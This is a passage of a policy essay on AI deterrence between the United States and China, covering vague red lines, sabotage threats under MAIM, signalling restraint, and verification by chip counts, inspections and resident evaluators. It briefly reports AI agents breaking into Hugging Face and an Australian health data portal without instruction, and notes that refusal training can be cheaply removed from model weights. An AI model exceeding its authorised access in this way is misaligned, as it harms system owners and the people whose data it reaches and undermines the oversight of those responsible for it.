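Wildeford and Delaney also describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its projects, promises massive retaliation for any attack, and makes it hard for rivals to judge its progress or predict its response. They call this risky, and the example above shows one reason. If the loss from retaliation could be anything up to 50, the cautious government waits, because 50 is worse than the 30 it fears from waiting. But if American secrecy raises the top of its range for a breakthrough to 60%, waiting looks worse than attacking, and the government attacks.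 As in the worked model of racing, vagueness about retaliation restrains the rival but vagueness about progress provokes it, and this strategy uses both.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI was evidently improving itself rapidly. If so, the threat of war is least believable while the evidence is unclear, which is when a vague red line is supposed to deter.

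Delaney later put numbers on the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Changing all three by 10 points in the same direction would lower it to 15% or raise it to 39%.

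### The defence of an imprecise line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the complaint that MAIM has no red lines by saying that it has one, the intelligence recursion. They say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If a recursion proved too fast for that, the inspections they propose could support an earlier red line.

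Their second answer, which they consider more important, is that deterrence doesn't need precise lines announced in advance. They write that "ambiguity can be an asset", meaning a policy of vagueness. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws often use loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. They expect talks between governments to clarify the rest. If talks fail, an early, limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

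Delaney reports similar arguments without endorsing them all. NATO hasn't said what a Russian jet would have to do in its airspace before someone shot it down, but Russia would probably intrude more if it were sure nothing would happen.

In these examples, a party can be sure of staying on the right side of the line without knowing where it is. A Russian pilot can stay out of NATO airspace, and a government that wants to avoid American retaliation can leave the power grid alone. A developer that uses AI to write more and more of its code has no such safe option, unless it gives up a method that its competitors use every day. The comparison with law is weaker still, because someone accused of acting unreasonably can look up earlier cases and gets a hearing from a judge who isn't a party to the dispute, while under MAIM there are no earlier cases and the accuser decides.

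Sabotage is also hard to use as a message when its source is hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters developers regardless of who is behind it. That may be true of deterrence, but if a developer mistakes covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, it learns nothing about where the line is. If it recognises sabotage but can't identify the culprit, it doesn't know whose line it has crossed or how to get back. Only the more open and more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder send a clear message.

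Their reply therefore refutes the claim that deterrence always requires exact lines, but its only answer to Abecassis's point that rivals can't observe this particular line relies on inspections that don't yet exist.

### Vague triggers and vague punishments

A threat can be vague about which act will bring punishment or about what the punishment will be. These two kinds of vagueness affect a cautious rival differently.

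Suppose a state gains one point for every percentage point of its AI research that it automates. A rival threatens to punish the state if it automates more than a certain share, and the punishment is the same however far the state goes past that line. If the state follows the maxmin rule, it plans for the lowest line and the heaviest punishment it can't rule out.

| Where the line is | Loss if punished | Value of stopping at the lowest possible line | Value of full automation | What the state does |
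| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 60 | Automates fully |
| 50% | Between 0 and 80 | 50 | 20 | Stops at 50% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 80 | 30 | 20 | Stops at 30% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 80 | 10 | 20 | Automates fully |

In the first two rows, the trigger is clear. A known loss of 40 does not stop the rival state, but a loss that could be anything from 0 to 80 does. The uncertainty deters only a cautious rival, since one that planned on the average loss of 40 would go ahead.

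In the last two rows the punishment is clear and the trigger is vague. If the line is somewhere between 30% and 70%, the state leaves a wide margin and stops at 30%, whereas a clear line at 50% with the same punishment would have let it go on to 50%. This is the benefit that supporters of vague lines have in mind. But if the line could be as low as 10%, obeying it for certain would mean giving up so much that the state prefers to finish the job and accept the punishment. These results don't depend on the maxmin rule. A state that thought every position in the range equally likely would make the same choices in both rows. (A loss of more than 90 would make the maxmin state stop at 10% in the last row, so a harsh enough threat can make up for a very vague line.)

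The vague trigger causes more trouble if the state has already moved. Suppose it has irreversibly automated 45% of its research when its rival announces a line somewhere between 30% and 70%. The state may already be over the line, so in the worst case, stopping at 45% brings punishment anyway and is worth −35, while full automation is still worth 20. It therefore continues, though it would have stopped if the rival had announced a clear line at 50%.

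A graduated response could solve this problem, which is the best argument for the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If a state that stopped at 45% risked a loss of only 10, stopping would be worth 35 and it would stop. But the state would have to believe that the mild response would stay mild, so the ladder needs to be clear even if the red line is vague.

The example also shows the problem with threatening only to undo forbidden progress through sabotage. A state that crossed a line at 50% would end up back at 50%, and apart from the wasted money, it would be no worse off than if it had stopped there.

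A cautious state will obey a threat with a clear trigger even if the punishment is uncertain, provided it can't rule out a severe one. Baker's warning to Iraq about chemical weapons was a threat of this kind. A cautious state will also obey a threat with a vague trigger, as long as it still has a worthwhile option that is certainly safe.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line earlier, at things foreign governments can measure, such as the number of advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A state would know whether it was over such a line. But the line would stop useful AI along with dangerous AI, and he accepts that it would delay some benefits. The leading countries might already be over it when it was announced, but they would know how to get back under it.

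*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the same approach to enforcement. According to its notes, similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, but the drafters stated it because they think clear incentives make deterrence more effective. Specifying when force is acceptable also lets other members review its use and object to abuse, which would be hard without stated rules.

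### Ambiguous thresholds for middle powers

Some advocates of AI deterrence give the opposite advice. They want middle powers such as France and Britain to announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds for responding to another country's AI development. The responses would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and become more severe only if these failed. The aim is to push the leading states into a joint project with shared controls.

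The argument for leaving the thresholds ambiguous is that an exact line could catch a government in Sagan's commitment trap, where it feels bound to carry out its threat once the line is crossed. This would be most dangerous for a middle power, because the state crossing the line might be a much stronger ally. The argument for issuing warnings early is that any state that feels threatened enough will eventually issue them anyway, and a warning during a crisis leaves no time to negotiate.

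One suggested threshold is the automation of a substantial part of AI research outside a cooperative framework. Others are broader, such as too little openness about how a country uses its computing power, or a lead that has become dangerous and hard to reverse. An American official couldn't be sure that the United States hadn't already crossed one of these broader thresholds. Pausing AI research wouldn't necessarily help, because the lead would remain. The threat of sabotage would then give Washington no reason to pause, and some reason to harden its data centres and hide more of its work.

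Several such announcements would make this worse. If five governments each published a vague threshold, and the leader had an independent 10% chance of already being over each one, it would have a 41% chance of being over at least one. More threats might still deter the leader because the possible punishment would be heavier, but only if it could see a way to comply with all of them.

It is also hard to make a threshold both ambiguous and justifiable. Other countries will accept a response as justified if they can see that someone crossed a line they recognise, and a clear line makes this easier to see. A middle power could keep most of the advantage of ambiguity by being clear about the trigger and vague about the response. It might announce that it would treat fully automated AI research outside an inspected project as a threat to its security, without saying what it would do. That would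 avoid the commitment trap, and a leader that wanted to be safe would know what not to do. The leader might still doubt that France or Britain would do anything serious.

### The red lines proposed in September 2026

In September 2026, the American expert Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese expert Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for explicit lines. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the dialogue as a product of "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The Straits Times carried Reuters' report on the proposals, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

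Sisson proposed that only humans be allowed to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines to prevent AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

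These lines restrict what states do with AI. A company could automate all of its research without crossing any of them, so they don't settle the dispute over MAIM. But they are easier to comply with than a vague threshold for AI development, since a government can keep its AI away from the other side's nuclear command systems and give up little that it wants. That may be why President Biden and Xi Jinping could agree on part of this in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Limits on AI development are harder to agree on. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that Beijing naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

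A state could also cross the proposed lines by accident. AI agents have already broken into systems without being told to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether an American had ordered it. Jiang's hotline is meant for such cases, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

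When Reuters reported the proposals, neither government had publicly endorsed them. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The AI passages quoted from the two official announcements in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no red lines. According to VOA, the governments still had to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came closest to the experts' language. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He didn't say which decisions that covers, or how either country would respond if the other left one of them to a machine.

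## Whether transparency and verification can calm a rival

The inspections that would make a threat of sabotage workable also appeal to people who dislike such threats, since learning the truth might calm a rival that is racing because it fears the worst. Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt helped start American work on the atomic bomb, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite his remark to show how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race.

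But a German denial in 1942 would have reassured nobody. Reassurance takes evidence, and gathering it can create dangers of its own.

### Evidence that sets a ceiling

In the worked model of racing, a maxmin rival held back only once the highest chance of domination it couldn't rule out fell below about 0.64. Even accurate, detailed evidence may not lower that highest chance.

An unverified statement usually leaves a rival's fear in place, since even an aggressive government would claim to mean no harm. Test results are better evidence, but they show only the least a developer's AI can do, and a frightened rival wants to know the most it can do.

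Accounting for chips can put a rough upper limit on the size of a secret training run. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Suppose a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that in practice. In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and 3,000 chips perform about 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A country that can account for all but 3,000 of its chips can therefore show that any secret 100-day training run used no more than about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, the limit is about 17 times higher.

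A limit on computing power does not fully limit capability, because a developer with better methods can do more with the same amount, as DeepSeek did. Still, a rival that knows the size of the largest possible secret project can use that size as the top of its range of estimates.

Inspectors inside a data centre could confirm that the chips are there and, with the right equipment, check whether the chips are training a new model or serving ordinary customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined cheat.

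Resident evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside an AI company, could examine the company's unreleased models and watch how its staff use them. Counting chips can't provide this information.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified statement | Almost nothing | Whatever the speaker wants to hide |
| Published test results | That the developer is weaker than it looks | Better models it hasn't released |
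| Chip counts | Secret training runs above a certain size | Better methods, and chips that nobody counted |
| Data-centre inspections | Forbidden work on the inspected machines | Work at other sites |
| Resident evaluators | Some dangerous practices, and some abilities of the models they see | Other models, and abilities their tests miss |

The last column matters most to a maxmin rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that adversaries would have to believe both that the AI systems they know about can't or won't be used against them and that there are no others. Suppose a rival fears that a known laboratory, and a possible hidden one, each have up to a 70% chance of giving its opponent domination. If inspectors cut the first figure to 20% but can't assess the second, the rival still plans for a 70% chance.

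The first claim can also stop being true. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. A rival that checked a model in March would need to know in June that nobody had changed it.

### What a refusal gives away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers disclose the quality of their goods when they can prove it and the law stops them from lying. The seller with the best goods will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best, so the seller with the second-best goods has a reason to speak up too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only the seller with the worst goods stays silent, so buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

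The same can happen to a state that is ahead in AI. Suppose the true chance that it will dominate its rival is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 70%, and the state can prove the figure. If every such state stayed silent, a rival that used the average would assume 40%, so any state with a lower figure would prove it. The remaining silent states would average 55%, so those below 55% would prove their figures too, and so on up to 70%. A maxmin rival would assume 70% as soon as a state stayed silent, without going through these steps.

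Opening the records also helps spies and saboteurs, though. Suppose this harms the leading state as much as 15 points of extra alarm would. If the rival plans on the average, states above 40% now keep quiet, and the rival plans on 55% when it meets silence. If the harm is 30 points, no state gains by proving anything, and the rival learns nothing from silence. A maxmin rival gets more states to disclose, because it punishes silence more heavily. States below 55% would open their records if the harm were 15 points, and states below 40% would if it were 30.

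Silence suggests guilt only when the silent party could have proved its innocence. Iraq in 2002 couldn't prove it had destroyed its weapons, because it had kept poor records of doing so. AI developers today are in a similar position, because few tools exist for proving what their models can't do. If there were cheap and trusted ways of checking, a government that declined to use them would look guilty.

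For a rival to learn from silence, it also has to be obvious what counts as good news. A seller always wants buyers to think its goods are better, but a state may want to look strong to deter an attack or weak to avoid sabotage. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed and unarmed leaders both turn inspectors away, so a rival can't tell from a refusal whether the leader is armed.

### Showing what one intends

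Even a perfect count of chips would show a rival only what a state could do, not whether it would exploit an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, considers how the United States could provide evidence of its intentions to adversaries who fear for their survival.

Their appendices adapt standard models of signalling between states. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The game then runs as follows:

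1. The United States makes some costly gesture of restraint, or none.
2. The rival decides whether to start a war to stop American AI development.
3. If there is no war, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose the rival would lose 30 units in a war and 100 if it were dominated. It will attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30%.

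Patell and Guest found that an expensive gesture doesn't reassure the rival, because an aggressive government will pay at least as much as a restrained one to appear restrained. The aggressive government gains more from avoiding the war, since it can go on to dominate everyone. Any cost high enough to deter it would therefore deter a restrained government too. This is true of money spent at the start and of costs that continue whatever the government does.

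Costs that fall only on a government that breaks its word can work, if they are bigger than the gain from breaking it. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a forfeit of 120 will restrain it and a forfeit of 40 won't. The rival still can't tell which type of government it faces, but it no longer needs to. (There is one exception, in which the gesture does reveal the type. An aggressive government will refuse to make it if it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use.)

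The hard part is finding a large enough penalty for breaking a promise. A broken promise would damage the country's reputation, but voters might not object to a betrayal that made them safer, and a state that dominated the world could tolerate foreign disapproval. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing something valuable under another country's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that a country with powerful AI might become so rich that losing the chips wouldn't matter to it, or might recover them by force.

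A government that is restrained today may also change leaders and turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. Once it has that advantage, the prize is larger than the forfeit. With the figures above, the rival will hold back only if it puts the chance of such a turn at 30% or less. A maxmin rival that can say only that the chance is between 5% and 40% will plan for 40% and attack.

The more ambitious option is to remove the choice altogether, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. A country might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to. It might also build weapons that work only in defence. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace only has to detect its own location, which is much easier than determining who attacked first.

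Such guarantees face technical problems. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. A system that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that would, and ordinary research can lead to new weapons. If a state limited some of its weapons, the rival would still worry about the rest.

The measures available now are milder. They include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Patell and Guest think several of these together might be enough. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

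The optimistic view depends on the rival's uncertainty. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to crush others. The more the rival doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs.

That is right for a rival that goes by averages. Suppose it thinks each of the three has a 20% to 80% chance of being true, given the ones before. If it takes the middle of each range, it puts the chance that all three are true at 12.5%, well below the 30% at which it would attack. But a maxmin rival multiplies the three highest figures and gets 51%, so its doubts don't calm it at all. It would hold back if American gestures brought just one of the three down from 80% to 45%, because the product would then be 29%. So a modest measure could work even on this rival, provided it sets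 a firm limit on something.

Words can also be misread in ways that these models leave out. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on Eric Drexler's blog AI Prospects, warns that vagueness that one culture accepts may look like deception to another, and that diplomacy cannot entirely resolve this.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

So far, learning the truth has either reassured rivals or made no difference, but it does harm in a line of theory that began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability depends on luck, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

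Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. Under total enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Under half enmity, it values a rival's success half as much as its own.

| Enmity | Capabilities range from | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
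| Total | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Total | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Half | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Half | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, and it would bear the extra risk if it won. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but they seldom win because they can only beat other weak teams. When teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. Under total enmity, a leader whose lead is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. As capability comes to matter more than risk-taking, weak winners become rare faster than close races do, so full knowledge becomes the most dangerous state.

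None of this comes from ambiguity, since the teams know the odds exactly. Ambiguity about the opponent's strength may not even change what they do. Take the case of total enmity in which each team knows only its own capability. The other team sets its safety at half its capability *y*, so its score is *y*/2. A team with capability *x* that chooses safety *s* wins if *y* is below 2(*x* − *s*). If *y* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, the team's expected payoff is

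2*s*(*x* − *s*) / μ,

which is highest when *s* is *x*/2, whatever μ is. A maxmin team that isn't sure whether μ is 2 or 4 plans on the stronger opponent, expects to do worse, and chooses the same level of safety.

The safest column assumes that teams don't know their own capability. Writing in 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was true of AI teams, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that release a new model every few months now know a great deal about their own capability. That leaves the last two columns, and which of them is safer varies. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

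Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption and got a more hopeful result. In their model of two states, a higher score makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead helps. In the main case they plot, with nearly total enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and less dangerous below it. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

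Openness may show two states that they are far apart, and then both relax, or that they are nearly level, and then both cut corners. When small leads decide the race, the second effect is larger. When luck plays a bigger part, a close rival has less to gain from cutting corners, so openness makes the race safer.

On this model, the value of openness in AI depends on how much a small lead is worth. People who expect AI to improve itself, so that a lead of a few months grows into domination, are predicting a very decisive race and should worry about publishing who is ahead. People who expect rivals to copy one another's advances quickly have better reason to favour openness. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a state will assume the worst about a rival it can't observe.

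Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with four cases, including the missile gap and the space race. They suggest that the United States might not have raced after Khrushchev's boasts about missiles if the Soviet lead had been real and proven. Sputnik did prove Soviet ability, the two countries turned out to be close in ability, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Their reading of the missile gap also fits poorly with the American build-up, which continued after 1961.

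### A pause when neither side knows who is ahead

A state's view of its own position also affects whether it would agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The paper bases the 15% figure on surveys of experts.

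The outcome depends mostly on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the value of a safe win. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and skill matters much more than luck. Under the model's formulas, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause too. A state that is behind is harder to persuade. If it is far enough behind to have only a 12% chance of winning an even contest, it will match the leader's pause only if the harm is more than 3.6 times the value of a safe win.

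Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how far apart they are. They expect doubt about this to make a pause easier, as ignorance makes a race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Whether it would depends on how the states deal with doubt. The table gives the value of each choice when the other state pauses and a loss of control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. The first column gives the chances of winning if both states pause.

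| What the state believes | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is level with its rival (50%) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| It is behind (12%) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| It is equally likely to be behind (12%) or ahead (88%) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| It could be anywhere from behind (12%) to ahead (88%), and it follows the maxmin rule | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The state in the third row judges each option by its average payoff, and its doubt makes pausing more attractive relative to racing, as Roussel and colleagues expected. The maxmin state in the last row races because it acts as if it were certainly behind. If both states use maxmin, both race, even if they are level and would have accepted a pause had they known it.

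Proof that the two states were level would make that pause possible, but proof that one was behind would leave it racing while the leader paused alone. Openness therefore helps this pair only if they are level. The model also represents only a single decision with two options, and Roussel and colleagues list verification among the practical problems that could defeat a moratorium both states wanted.

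### Inspections that expose targets

Arms control is rare, even though most governments would rather not pay for an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame the need for monitoring. An agreement has to reveal enough about a state's forces to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to defeat it. They find this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War, and estimate that the resulting failures of arms control account for nearly 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. According to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by Jane Vaynman, the information that a monitor needs can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

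An agreement can fail even when both sides want it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's highest estimate of the danger starts at 70% and falls by one point for every 5% of a country's data centres that it can inspect. If the rival needs that estimate to be below 64%, it must inspect more than 30% of the data centres. If the country thinks that opening more than 20% would leave it too exposed to attack, no level of inspection will satisfy both.

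The problem is worse where rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, as they would under MAIM. An inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling has also learned how to shut it down, and may work for the same government as the saboteurs.

Voluntarily revealing a secret military capability raises a similar difficulty, because it may deter a rival but also gives the rival a chance to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of such capabilities in the Cold War, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job, or if the rival would struggle to respond.

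By that reasoning, a government will willingly reveal a large data centre, which it couldn't hide anyway, but keep quiet about a software flaw that its AI has found in a rival's power grid, because the rival could repair the flaw in a day. These disclosures will make the government look strong without helping the rival set an upper limit on what it is hiding.

The solution is a measurement that reveals one fact and little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a good example. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors used a detector to distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads emitted, without delaying Soviet operations for long. Some of the chip-monitoring devices that researchers have proposed are similarly meant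 to confirm that a machine is following a rule without revealing the model it is running.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Researchers have no such test for whether an AI system will do something harmful. Some are trying to learn what a model knows by studying its internal workings, but their methods aren't yet good enough to convince every expert, let alone a hostile government. AI also advances quickly while treaties take years, so the technology may have changed by the time negotiators agree on what to measure.

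A missile in a silo is also plainly a weapon, whereas the same AI model may run a call centre and analyse intercepted messages. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. The effect depends mostly on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Technologies are hardest to monitor when their uses are hard to distinguish and they have spread widely, because inspectors must see a great deal to recognise a violation and will see many military secrets in the process.

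Hickey (2024) finds in *The GPT Dilemma* that civilian and military uses of large AI models are hard to tell apart at every stage. Computers that model the climate can also simulate a war, a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could sort the wounded on a battlefield, and a company's logistics software could supply an army. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, thinks computing power offers the best chance of distinguishing the two, though doing so would still be difficult. Even if an inspector honestly reported that a data centre served only civilian customers, a rival would still have to ask how quickly that could change.

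Rendall and colleagues write that software also "escapes easy counting" and that existing assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often off target. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A hidden cyberattack could make this worse, because a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its systems. Both governments could then go to war confident of winning.

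Measurements of a single model can vary widely. METR, a research organisation that tests leading AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. METR said these figures weren't robust, and it had already warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

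METR had every reason to make its estimate accurate. A foreign intelligence service, with less access and more to fear, would probably face a wider range than METR did, and a maxmin government, which plans for the worst case, would assume the top of that range. Publishing an estimate like METR's is honest, but it may alarm a rival that had never considered 270 hours.

### What governments and companies had agreed by October 2026

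The companies have gone furthest with resident evaluators, at least in their public commitments. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same.

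Evaluators could ease each company's fear that its competitors have quietly relaxed their safeguards, if the firms let them publish what they find. Beijing has less reason to trust the evaluators, because it didn't choose them and their findings wouldn't cover a secret government project.

The American companies have made promises, but the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU's AI Act rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

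These inspections carry penalties for refusal, so the regulator can learn something from a company's silence. But the Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which rival governments fear most. The Commission must also protect the trade secrets it learns, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can read its files.

The United States and China so far have only the agreement that Trump and Xi reached in September to talk and to report AI incidents. Washington announced the talks on the 25th as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing's statement the next day called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the American account said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

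Fujimoto and Benz distinguish arms control, which limits weapons, from confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting anything. The dialogue is a confidence-building measure. After a break-in by an American AI agent, a prompt call through the incident channel might help to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in. But the call would still be an unverified statement, and Beijing would not learn from it which country was ahead or what either meant to do with its lead. As of 7 October 2026, the two governments had not yet held their next exchange, which was due by November.
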